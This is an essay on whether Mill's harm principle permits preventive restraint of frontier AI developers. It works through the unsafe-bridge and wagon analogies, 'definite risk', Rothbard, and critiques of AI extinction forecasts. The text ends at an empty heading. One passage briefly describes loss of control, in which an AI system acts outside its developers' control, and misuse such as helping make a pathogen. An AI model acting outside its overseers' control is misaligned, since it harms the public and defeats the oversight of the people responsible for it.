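# Mill's harm principle and the preventive restraint of frontier AI

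## Mill's harm principle and the risks of frontier AI

The harm principle is a rule about when society may force people to do something or stop them from doing it. Its classic statement comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873). Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that "the only purpose for which power can be rightfully exercised" over a competent adult "against his will, is to prevent harm to others". That the restraint would make him happier is not enough, and neither is everyone else's opinion that he is behaving badly. Those are grounds for arguing with him or pleading with him, but he keeps the last word. (Some scholars prefer the name "liberty principle" for the same rule.)

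Governments now have to decide whether to restrain the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The fear is catastrophic risk, the possibility that such systems will cause mass death or comparable damage to society, up to human extinction. No AI system has caused such harm, and perhaps none ever will. A legal limit on building or releasing these systems would therefore be a preventive restraint, imposed before the harm occurs, and it might bind people who would never have caused any. Does Mill's principle permit such a restraint?

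Some writing on AI policy assumes that Mill's harm principle permits the preventive restraint of frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that free societies, including those built on classical liberalism, have a legitimate interest in constraining the catastrophic misuse of brand-new technologies, and cites Mill in a footnote. The claim may well be right, but a footnote isn't enough to establish it, because Mill's text contains support for both sides.

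### The two maxims

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill summarizes his doctrine in two maxims. The first is that "the individual is not accountable to society for his actions" when they are self-regarding, meaning that they affect nobody's interests but his own. The second concerns other-regarding conduct, and holds that the individual is accountable for actions "prejudicial to the interests of others". Society may punish him for these, by law or by public disapproval, if it thinks its own protection requires this.

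Almost everything a person does eventually affects other people, so Mill treats conduct as self-regarding when it affects the agent directly and "in the first instance". He also allows conduct that affects others if they consent freely and without being deceived. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, a boxer whose nose is broken in the ring is harmed, but he accepted the risk and has no fair complaint.

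On the reading in The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, Mill holds that conduct doesn't harm other people even slightly if it affects them only because they think it foolish or wrong. There is therefore no harm to weigh against liberty. Someone who finds the attempt to build a thinking machine arrogant or creepy has no claim against the builders on that ground.

Mill wrote about individuals, but companies build the leading AI systems. His principle seems to apply to companies through one of the liberties in his opening chapter, the freedom of adults to unite "for any purpose not involving harm to others". If so, a company's claim to be left alone is no stronger than that of the people in it, and is subject to the same condition.

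### Why harm is necessary but not sufficient

Mill holds that only "damage, or probability of damage" to the interests of others can justify society's interference, but he warns against concluding that it always does.

Mill's main example is the losing competitor. Whoever gets into an overcrowded profession, or comes first in a competitive examination, gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. The losers are worse off, but society leaves the winner alone because people generally do better when they can pursue their aims without worrying about such consequences. Society objects only when someone wins by fraud, treachery or force.

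Free trade works the same way. In *On Liberty*, Mill calls trade "a social act" because anyone who sells goods to the public affects the interests of others, and so comes within society's jurisdiction. Governments once fixed prices and regulated manufacture on that basis. Mill thinks this was a mistake in practice, because free competition gives people cheaper and better goods than control does. The case for free trade rests on that result, separately from the principle of individual liberty. In the same passage, he accepts that the state may, in principle, act against the adulteration of goods and make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs.

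Together the two cases give a two-stage test. The first question is whether the conduct threatens the interests of others. If it doesn't, society may not interfere. If it does, "society has jurisdiction over it", in Mill's phrase, and the second question, which reflects his utilitarianism, is whether interfering would do more good than harm. Mill explains early in the book that interference can fail this second test because people may act better when left to their own judgement, or because the attempt to control them may produce greater evils than it prevents.

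Scholars disagree about whether the competition case fits this pattern. The political theorist Saunders argues in *J.S. Mill and Market Harms* that it does. On this reading, competitive losses are harms of the relevant kind, so society could intervene, but it doesn't because intervention would be bad policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry instead takes Mill's official position to be that the principle doesn't apply to such losses. It suggests that Mill could better reply that losing a fair contest isn't a harm in the relevant sense, since the loser had a right to compete for the job but no right to the job. Mill's text seems to support Saunders, because Mill uses the competitor to show that harm is sometimes not enough to justify intervention, and the example would be a strange choice if the loser had suffered no harm.

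The dispute matters little for catastrophic risk, because being killed is a harm on any reading. It matters more for jobs. A worker who loses his job to a cheaper AI system closely resembles the losing competitor. If Saunders is right, society may help him by restraining the technology, provided that this does more good than harm. If competitive losses fall outside the principle, he would need some other argument for restraint.

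Readers of Mill also differ on how strongly harm to others supports regulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes strong sufficiency, on which harm to others conclusively justifies regulation, from weak sufficiency, on which harm is a reason that other reasons can outweigh. It attributes only the weak version to Mill, who wrote of a "prima facie case" for punishing hurtful acts. Saunders thinks the principle is weaker still. On his reading, it only rules out grounds for coercion other than harm to others, and Mill merely assumes that preventing harm is often a good reason to act. On both accounts, a regulator who has shown that an AI system endangers the public must still weigh that danger against the reasons not to restrict the system.

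### Probability of damage

Mill's phrase was "damage, *or probability of damage*", so society doesn't have to wait for an injury before it intervenes. Elsewhere he requires that the conduct be "calculated to produce evil to some one else", but "calculated" here has its older sense of "likely" and doesn't imply a plan. A developer's good intentions therefore don't take its conduct outside the principle.

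*J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* makes the same point about risk, and adds that in practice a law may have to forbid every action of a certain type even though some instances would hurt nobody. Drunk driving is the familiar example, and Glod uses it from a broadly libertarian standpoint in *Mill's Applications of the Harm Principle*. He insists that a drunk man behind the wheel poses a different kind of risk from the same man drunk in his living room. Some libertarians might instead punish only the drivers who cause actual damage, since most drunk drivers presumably get home without hitting anyone.

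So on Mill's terms, the fact that AI hasn't yet caused a catastrophe isn't a sufficient objection to restraining it. But the drunk-driving case is easier, because a long record of crashes shows roughly how dangerous drunk drivers are, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that Mill never fixed how probable a harm must be. He did write in one place of a "definite risk", and Riley, in *John Stuart Mill*, uses those terms to describe the usual interpretation, which is that society has no authority over conduct that poses no definite risk to others. The dispute is therefore over which risks count as definite and what they entitle society to do.

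### What frontier AI is, and how it could cause harm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, unlike software built for a single job. For example, one such system may produce text, images and video and perform actions on a computer, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts.

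A model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to input. Developers produce the weights in a training run, a huge computation in which specialised chips process enormous quantities of text and other data while a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. They then refine the model for particular tasks. Frontier development has become very expensive, and only a few firms do it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* counts this concentration as an advantage for regulation, because officials can monitor a few large firms without a great expansion of the state.

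Mill's principle is hard to apply to frontier AI because developers train a model's weights rather than design them, and so can't simply inspect the weights to learn what the model will be able to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in the world. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Much of the evidence takes this form, which is far less definite than the odds that a drunk driver will cause harm.

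A company can keep a model's weights on its own machines and sell access, which lets it watch for abuse and cut users off. Or it can publish them as open weights that anyone can download and run. Publication helps researchers and firms with little money, but the company can't recall the copies, other people can remove the safeguards fairly easily, and nobody monitors how the model is used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as an international problem because the risks cross borders and can't be reversed.

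Frontier AI could lead to harm in two ways. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance by having it find the weak points in a hospital's network. In loss of control, the system acts outside its developers' control. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for a more extreme case, in which nobody controls the system and there is no clear path to regaining control.) The difference matters for Mill because in misuse, but not in loss of control, the developer's actions lead to harm through another person's free choice.

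A model could also cause damage before it goes on sale. If selling a model is trade, it falls within society's jurisdiction, like selling anything else. A model that never leaves the company's own data centre has no buyers, so jurisdiction over it has to rest on the probability of damage alone. Its use is not clearly a private affair, because developers already use AI systems internally to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes among its priorities ways for outside authorities to know about such internal uses when they cross regulatory thresholds.

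### The range of possible restraints

Whether society should restrain frontier AI is too coarse a question, because the possible measures differ greatly in how much they burden the people subject to them. Mill discussed a wide range of restraints, mostly in connection with poisons and alcohol.

| Measure | What it could mean for frontier AI | Nearest case in *On Liberty* |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The developer must publish what its tests revealed about a model's dangers | A label on a dangerous drug |
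| Registration | The developer must report large training runs or new models and keep records | A register of who bought a poison |
| Liability | The developer must pay, or face punishment, after its model harms someone | Punishment for acts that hurt others |
| Licensing | The developer needs permission, which the authority can withdraw | A drink-seller's licence, which the state withdraws after repeated breaches of the peace |
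| Prohibition | Nobody may train or release models of a certain kind | A ban on poisons, if murder were their only use |

Unlike the other restraints, liability takes effect after the harm, so it isn't strictly preventive, though the prospect of paying damages may make a company more careful beforehand. It is least useful for the worst outcomes, because no company could fully compensate the victims of a disaster whose damages exceed its assets.

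The first stage of the two-stage test is to decide whether the conduct threatens others, and the answer is the same for every row of the table. The second stage must be worked through separately for each row. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* illustrates this with Mill's evidence to a Royal Commission in 1870 on laws that subjected prostitutes to compulsory medical examination. Mill was willing to contemplate examining both the women and their male clients if anyone was to be examined. If only one group was to be examined, he preferred the men, partly because he thought the procedure far more degrading for women. So once the threat of harm makes interference a legitimate option, the choice of whom to restrain and how depends on the burdens each option would impose.

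Mill thought that laws meant to stop people from obtaining a product, such as Maine's ban on alcohol, wronged the buyer and not the seller. By analogy, the strongest complaint against a ban on some class of AI model may come from people who wanted it for harmless purposes, who would lose nothing under a duty to publish test results.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, society may suffer serious harm in the meantime. Mill's principle doesn't remove the dilemma, and his readers could apply it in at least four ways. On the strictest view, conduct must pose a definite risk before society may restrain it, so conjecture about what future models might do isn't enough. Others would weigh the probability and size of the harm against the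 value of the activity, which could justify restraint even where the chance of disaster is small. Some philosophers hold that imposing a serious risk on people without their consent wrongs them even if the harm never comes. A view closer to Mill's own treatment of poisons would keep dangerous goods available but require a record of who supplies and obtains them.

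## Why the unsafe bridge is a poor model for frontier AI

Mill's own example of preventing an accident seems to settle the matter without any of these views. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, a man is about to cross a bridge that somebody has "ascertained" to be unsafe. He apparently doesn't know this, and there is no time to tell him. Mill thinks that an official, or anyone else, may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river.

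Mill then considers a case where the bridge might give way, but nobody is certain that it will. The man may now have a reason for crossing that makes the risk worth taking. His daughter may be ill on the far bank, or he may enjoy crossing unsafe bridges. Mill thinks that only the man can judge whether his motive is good enough, so other people should warn him and then let him go. Mill makes exceptions for children and for anyone who is delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

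The unsafe bridge is a poor model for frontier AI because Mill's rule of warning without preventing depends on the man who decides to cross being the only one who would fall. If the rule did apply to frontier AI, a government could publish its concerns but would then have to let developers proceed. Nobody has established that the next model will cause a catastrophe, so there is at most a danger, and the people who run AI companies are competent adults who know about the warnings.

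### Soft paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people against their will for their own good. Mill mostly rejects it, and the bridge example shows how much of it he would allow. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* distinguishes a defect in the man's decision (he doesn't know the bridge is unsafe) from a bad consequence (he falls). Mill allows interference only when both are present. If the man knows the bridge is unsafe and crosses anyway, the bad consequence alone doesn't justify stopping him.

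This position is now usually called soft paternalism. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop a competent adult whose choice is fully informed and voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) shows the difference with a variant of Mill's case, in which the man speaks only Japanese and nobody present can explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and wants to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him proceed.

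The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg introduced the distinction in *Legal Paternalism* (1971). He concluded, in a passage Arneson quotes in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), that the state may prevent self-regarding harmful conduct only when it is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when officials need to intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg later required a choice to be "voluntary enough", a standard that rises as the threatened harm becomes larger and more irreversible. A man who risks his life on the bridge would therefore need to meet a higher standard than one who risks only getting wet. Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, objects that nobody can set such a threshold objectively.

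Soft paternalists also limit what we may do after the first interference. On The Victorian Web's account, we did nothing wrong if the man turns out to resent our stopping him, because we couldn't have known. But we may not stop him again.

That limit matters because Mill's remark about what the man desires is open to abuse. An official could claim to know what people really want, and then describe any restraint as a favour to them. *On Liberty and the Real Will* (1970) takes the bridge passage as its starting point. The remark doesn't show that stopping an AI developer takes nothing from him that he wants, even if no developer desires a catastrophe. A developer who knows the risk and carries on wants to run it for the sake of what he hopes to gain, and Mill's remark covers only a fall that is certain.

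Mill's exception for people too excited or absorbed to think clearly would justify very little restraint of companies that are racing each other, even if it applied to them. Under soft paternalism, the state could make them pause until they had calmed down and read the warnings, but would then have to let them continue.

The debate over the unsafe bridge is about protecting people from their own choices. Arneson points out that interference to protect other people, who haven't consented, isn't paternalistic. If an AI catastrophe would mostly kill people outside the AI companies, the dispute between hard and soft paternalists has little bearing on whether governments may prevent it.

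### The overloaded wagon

Suppose a carter wants to take an overloaded wagon across the bridge while a hundred people are at a market underneath. An engineer thinks there is about a one in ten chance that the bridge will collapse on them. The carter is sober and has heard the estimate, and he wants to cross because a customer will pay him on delivery.

Mill's main reason for leaving the walker alone doesn't justify leaving the carter alone. The carter may be the best judge of whether his fee is worth a one-in-ten chance of his own death, but he has no special insight into whether it is worth the same risk to other people, who get none of the money.

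Mill's exceptions no longer matter either. Anyone could do more than warn the walker only if he was a child, delirious, or lost in thought. Officials may have grounds to stop the carter even if he is clear-headed, because those grounds don't depend on the quality of his decision.

A warning also achieves less in the carter's case. The walker is the one at risk and, once warned, can stay off the bridge. The carter may decide that the fee is worth the risk. Warning the people at the market helps if they have time to leave, though they could fairly ask why they should have to move.

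The carter still doesn't desire to fall, and if the collapse were certain, that would be a reason to think he loses little by being stopped. But that argument is no longer needed, because the danger to the crowd beneath him is enough to justify stopping him. It would justify stopping him even if he were suicidal, whereas a soft paternalist has to let a suicidal walker cross once it is clear that he knows what he is doing.

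Some of Mill's reasons against restraint still apply. Officials can be wrong about bridges, and the wagon may contain medicine that a town needs. Mill also holds that "all restraint, *quâ* restraint, is an evil", so if the carter can make the crossing safe by unloading half his cargo, or if people can leave the market for ten minutes, officials should prefer that to turning him back. These reasons belong to the second stage of the two-stage test and don't show that the crossing is the carter's own business.

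The distinction between certainty and danger changes its role in the same way. When the walker faces only a danger, and not certain harm, other people may warn him but not stop him by force. With the carter, the size of the danger affects how strong the case for stopping him is, and perhaps whether there is one. One chance in a million might well be too small to justify any interference. But uncertainty about whether the people underneath will be harmed isn't enough by itself to rule out stopping him.

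Parliament treated real bridges in much this way. Two years after Mill's book appeared, the *Locomotive Act 1861* restricted the use of road locomotives on suspension and other bridges. If a notice on a bridge said that it could carry only ordinary traffic, the driver needed permission from the surveyor or from whoever had to repair the bridge. For Mill's walker, such a notice would have been only advice. The Act also made locomotive owners pay for damage to bridges and let a minister prohibit locomotives that were dangerous to the public. Presumably Parliament cared about the cost of bridges as well as about lives, but in both cases it was protecting people other than the driver.

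A frontier developer resembles the carter much more than the walker. The comparison is imperfect, because the engineer's estimate of the bridge's strength rests on a kind of experience that nobody has with AI catastrophes. That could weaken the case for restraint a good deal, but the developer, unlike the walker, would still be exposing other people to the risk, however uncertain it is.

### Attempts to save the analogy

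Developers might correctly reply that they are on the bridge too, and this probably makes them more careful. But Mill's rule requires more than shared risk. Feinberg notes that Mill's whole discussion of paternalism presupposes a class of conduct that is primarily self-regarding and affects other people only indirectly, remotely and therefore trivially. Taking the wagon across the bridge isn't in that class. If the bridge falls and kills everyone, 100 of the 101 dead will have had no part in the decision to cross. If an AI catastrophe killed all of humanity, the employees of a company with 5,000 staff would make up fewer than one in a million of the dead.

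The carter's willingness to cross also does not show that the risk is reasonable. He may overestimate the bridge's safety. Even if he has judged it correctly, he has weighed the danger to himself against his fee, and the risk is less worthwhile for someone who faces the same danger and earns nothing.

In *On Liberty*, Mill lets any number of people settle by mutual agreement the things that "regard no persons but themselves", so ten friends could agree to cross an unsafe bridge together. But if every employee and shareholder of an AI company signed a statement accepting the risk of catastrophe, the company would still lack the agreement of nearly everyone exposed to that risk.

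Users choose to use these systems and agree to the terms, and their consent matters for some harms. Suppose someone relies on a chatbot for investment tips, knowing that it makes mistakes, and loses his savings. If the state restrains the developer to protect such users from themselves, its reason is paternalistic, even though the developer is the one who loses some freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this impure paternalism. Its example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restrains the manufacturer to protect smokers who know the dangers and smoke anyway. It contrasts this with stopping a manufacturer from polluting the air, because the people who breathe the air haven't consented.

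Catastrophic risk is like the pollution. Suppose a developer's model helps a terrorist make a pathogen. The people who catch the disease needn't be the developer's customers, and a customer who accepted the terms of service accepted them only for himself. In the bridge example, users are like passengers who climbed onto the wagon knowing exactly what it carried. Their agreement may remove their own complaint, but it doesn't remove the complaint of the people at the market.

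People's purchases of AI products don't show that they accept the risk. This weakens the more ambitious reply that the public as a whole has accepted the risk because people keep buying these products and electing governments that permit them. Mill writes that a person's "voluntary choice is evidence" that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. That is sensible when the choice affects what he gets, as when a walker avoids a fall by staying off the bridge. But someone who cancels her subscription to an AI system is as exposed to a catastrophe as she was before, so her continued payment is evidence only that she finds the product useful, and she may still object to the risk.

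Voting is a better candidate for consent, because voters can change the rules for everybody. But a majority's vote isn't the consent of each person it binds, and Mill, who warned about the tyranny of the majority, would be an odd authority to cite for the view that it is. Children and foreigners, who would be among the victims of a global disaster, don't vote. More importantly, if the public can accept a risk on everyone's behalf by voting for a government that permits it, it can also refuse the risk by voting for a government that doesn't. An election might therefore explain why no restraint exists now, but it can't show that a restraint would be illegitimate, which is what the developer needs to show.

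These replies all fail because the people who agree to the risk are at most some of those who would bear it. The conduct therefore isn't self-regarding, which is enough here whether or not imposing such a risk is also a wrong in itself.

### Ascertained danger and warnings

The bridge example still helps with the extreme case. If Mill allows a stranger to use force on an innocent man to save him from a bridge known to be unsafe, he can hardly object to force that saves a crowd from such a bridge. If investigators had established that an AI system would kill people once switched on, and there was no time to persuade its owner to leave it off, the owner's claim to liberty would be very weak. The hard cases are those in which nobody has established the danger so definitely.

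Mill's example also assumes that somebody inspected the bridge before the man arrived, but Mill doesn't discuss who did this or by what right. With the wagon, there is a natural case for making the carter wait while an engineer looks at the bridge, particularly if the wait is an hour and the bridge has begun to creak. Like the soft paternalist's temporary intervention, the delay gives time to find something out before deciding. But its purpose is to protect the people underneath, so the carter's state of mind is irrelevant. Unlike the walker, he couldn't automatically end the delay by consenting, but evidence that the bridge is sound would end it.

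Mill thinks the law may require a warning label on a dangerous drug, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. Dworkin makes a similar point about loans in *Paternalism*. A law that forces lenders to reveal the true rate of interest doesn't limit the borrower's liberty, unless we stretch "liberty" to include borrowing without knowing the rate. The law compels the lender, just as a duty to publish test results would compel the AI developer, who would still be free to sell.

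A duty to warn would help users most, because they can decide whether to rely on a system once they know its faults. It might also help hospitals and officials prepare for misuse. The rest of the public would learn something about the risk, but they couldn't avoid it by choosing not to use the system, as Mill's walker can by staying off the bridge.

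## The view that only a definite risk justifies restraint

A developer compared to the carter may reply that nobody has an engineer's estimate of the risk from AI. On the strictest of the four views, this rules out restraint, because the risk of an AI catastrophe is too vague to be a "definite risk". But Mill may not have meant that phrase in the sense the developer's argument needs.

### The drunken policeman

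In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill considers the objection that hardly any conduct affects only the person who engages in it, since a man who ruins himself also hurts his family and sets a bad example. Mill grants that the man's conduct has these effects, but he thinks society should punish the wrong done to others, not the vice that led to it. A man whose extravagance leaves him unable to pay his debts deserves blame for failing his creditors, and he would deserve the same blame if he had put the money he owed them into the most prudent investment.

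Mill would punish nobody simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. His general rule is that a case stops being a matter of liberty and becomes one of morality or law whenever there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public.

Mill contrasts definite risk with injury that is "merely contingent, or, as it may be called, constructive" (roughly, injury that exists only by inference). Conduct causes only this kind of injury when it "neither violates any specific duty to the public, nor occasions perceptible hurt" to any assignable (identifiable) person except the agent. Mill thinks society can bear this inconvenience for the sake of freedom.

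This passage appeals to opponents of restraining AI. *Place of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion in On Liberty* treats "definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to someone's interests as what Mill means by harm. If so, conduct that poses only an indefinite risk isn't harmful, and restraining it fails the first stage of the two-stage test, before anyone weighs the restraint's benefits and drawbacks. Riley says that on the usual interpretation, society should not even consider regulating such conduct, though he thinks other interpretations are possible.

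But Mill's next sentence is about punishing grown people "for not taking proper care of themselves", so the injuries he tells society to put up with are side effects of self-neglect, such as a drunkard's failure to be as useful as he might have been. They don't include a small chance of killing strangers. Mill's reason for tolerance, that society can bear the inconvenience, doesn't apply to a catastrophe either.

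### Four readings of "definite"

Mill never defines "definite." His phrase "assignable individual" suggests that it could mean the victims are identifiable, which would exclude nearly every catastrophic risk, since nobody knows who would die in an engineered pandemic. But Mill says the damage may be to the public, and he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty even though nobody can say in advance who will be harmed.

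The policeman is also a counterexample to reading "definite" as "highly probable". A policeman who is drunk on duty probably does no damage on most nights, but Mill would punish him anyway. So a developer who shows that a catastrophe is unlikely hasn't yet shown that the risk is indefinite.

"Definite" could also mean that someone can explain how the conduct would lead to the damage. This fits Mill's drunk policeman. The public relies on him to stop crimes, and he can't do that properly when drunk, so the explanation needs no statistics. It also fits what Mill says about bad examples, because a mechanism that could as easily have the opposite effect is a poor reason for coercion. He argues that people who see a vice usually see its painful consequences as well, so the example should do more good than harm.

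The remaining possibility is that there must be good evidence for the probability, whatever it is. Mill's last chapter offers some support for this. He would generally let people drink, but would put a special legal restriction on a man already convicted of violence while drunk. The man's own record justifies the restriction, where a general tendency of drinkers to get into fights would not. Mill seems to want evidence about the conduct in question, though he doesn't ask for a numerical probability.

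The text therefore best supports requiring a specified mechanism and some evidence that it operates in the case at hand. It doesn't require identifiable victims or a high probability. Anyone who wants a stricter standard, such as a well-founded numerical probability, needs an argument that isn't in the passage.

### Rothbard's stricter rule

One argument for this view is that a looser standard would leave the harm principle with no force. Almost any activity raises the chance of some harm, so an official who only had to point to a possible harm could forbid almost anything.

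Murray Rothbard, an American economist and libertarian, made this argument in Mises Daily's *The Right to Self-Defense*, an extract from his book *The Ethics of Liberty*. His theory rests on property rights, whereas Mill's rests on utility. He allows force only against an invasion of someone's person or property. A threat counts as an invasion only if it is "palpable, immediate, and direct" and someone has begun an overt act. A robber who pulls a gun meets this standard, but a man across the street who merely looks angry does not.

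Rothbard's main example is the American prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s, which its supporters defended by arguing that drinking made unspecified people more likely to commit crimes. By the same reasoning, he says, the state should force everybody to take vitamins, because people who don't take them become irritable and irritable people commit more crimes. He concludes that once we accept "vague and future" threats as grounds for restraint, we can excuse any tyranny.

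Under Rothbard's rule, a government could hardly ever restrain the training of an AI model, since training is not an overt act against anyone. But Rothbard conflates vague threats with future ones. A bomb set to go off next year is a future threat, but it is not vague. The vitamin argument is weak because the evidence for each step is so poor, and it would be just as weak if the predicted crimes were imminent.

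His demand for immediacy makes sense against a robber, because the victim can wait until the gun comes out and still defend himself. It makes much less sense when the first overt sign of danger might come too late for anyone to respond. The demand also seems to rule out Mill's restriction on the violent drinker. Some libertarians may accept that result, but then they can't claim Mill's support.

Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) sets a more moderate libertarian standard. It accepts that AI might in rare cases justify a state governor's use of emergency powers, but only after "objective, verifiable findings". Public anxiety wouldn't be enough, and neither would an AI company's warning that no independent party had examined. The standard requires evidence of a threat, but it doesn't require that an attack has begun.

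### Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction forecasts

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) gives the fullest argument that the evidence about AI falls short. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published it in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They don't rely on Mill, but a strict reader of Mill could adopt their argument unchanged.

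Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a probability has no authority by itself. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, but a government that restricts people because of a probability must give them an explanation, which it has to get from the forecaster. They think a forecaster could provide that explanation in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction by AI.

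Estimating a risk by induction requires what forecasters call a reference class, a set of similar cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no useful reference class. People have suggested using the extinctions of other animals, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people, but none of these is much help in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

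Narayanan and Kapoor concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and forecasters have done well on some events with no obvious precedent. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. But the forecasters could draw on earlier wars and on news that changed from week to week. The example shows that forecasting can sometimes work without a neat reference class, but not that anyone can forecast extinction.

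A good theory can let us deduce a risk without having experienced the harm. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can estimate how often such impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, because the system is purely physical. With AI, the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that a human-level system would need by assuming that it would need about as much as a brain. Even if they are right, their estimate doesn't measure the risk of losing control of such a system.

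This step seems correct but incomplete, because a theory can explain how a harm would come about without yielding a number. For example, an engineer may know that rust is weakening a bridge but have no way to calculate when it will fall.

**Judgement.** What remains is the forecaster's opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", who are skilled general forecasters, spent months trying to persuade each other. They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

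| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper quartile is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile. Few participants changed their minds, and their written reasons were mostly speculation that anybody might offer. The figures are now historical, since they predate all of today's frontier models.

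Defenders of forecasting reply that people who don't give a number usually use a word like "negligible", which different people understand very differently. Suppose one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%. They can then ask what each would think after an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the power grid for a day. If the first person's estimate would jump to one in a thousand while the second's would barely move, they have learned that the second already expected such attacks, which is useful to know even if both estimates are poor.

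Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts of their own, without numbers. They write that policies restricting AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting under the essay asks how they can be confident of this if the subject is so uncertain.

Unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting, and a common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens. But in a footnote they set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want restrictions should have to justify their figures. Who bears the burden of proof has no bearing on how large the risk is. Even the superforecasters' median is about one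 chance in 260, though Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it may be a vast overestimate.

### Can a track record settle whom to believe?

A forecaster who can't explain a number might still ask to be trusted because of past accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a track record can't justify this trust for rare events. Suppose two people, F and G, forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G.

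G's floor, *ε*, is 0.01 here, and G goes wrong only on a fraction *ε* of the events. On those events, F's expected advantage is of order *ε* under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and of order *ε*² under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome. Averaged over all events, the advantage is of order *ε*² for the logarithmic score and *ε*³ for the Brier score. Luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores varies by about √(0.1/*N*). For that variation to be smaller than F's advantage, *N* must be of order 1/*ε*⁴ (a hundred million forecasts) for the logarithmic score and 1/*ε*⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score.

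These numbers hold only if F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck affects both scores equally and cancels out. *N* then falls to order 1/*ε*² under either rule, or roughly a hundred thousand with the constants included. Only about a thousand of those forecasts would concern events with a probability below 1%, and the rest do nothing to separate F from G. So a tester who asked both of them about a thousand suitably rare events would have a good chance of catching G. That is a lot of work, but the essay is wrong to call G's error "empirically undetectable".

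The essay's better objection to track records is that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another. If a brilliant forecaster of elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe him, because elections are nothing like alien landings. Similarly, G's record on floods and bankruptcies may be weak evidence of his judgement about AI. His record on AI should be better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests. We have reason to discount the reassurances of someone whom AI progress has repeatedly surprised, although a person who predicts test scores well could still be bad at predicting disasters.

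### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

Poor evidence alone doesn't bar a government from acting, so the argument needs another premise. Narayanan and Kapoor use what they call a core principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They think high estimates of extinction risk are beliefs of this kind.

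The principle is closer to the views of the twentieth-century philosopher John Rawls than to Mill's. Mill asks whether conduct threatens other people and doesn't require that the person restrained could accept the evidence. The principle is most attractive in disputes about religion or the good life, where the state can usually stay out without anyone getting hurt.

It is less attractive for disputes about danger. Suppose the carter finds a second engineer, as competent as the first, who thinks the bridge is sound. Reasonable people can now reject the claim that the crossing is dangerous. It would be odd if that settled the matter and left the people at the market to hope that the second engineer was right. They too would live with the consequences of a controversial belief, that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that only the restraint involves coercion by the state, so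 the carter's claim comes first. Whether it does depends on who bears the burden of proof.

### Have Narayanan and Kapoor changed their position?

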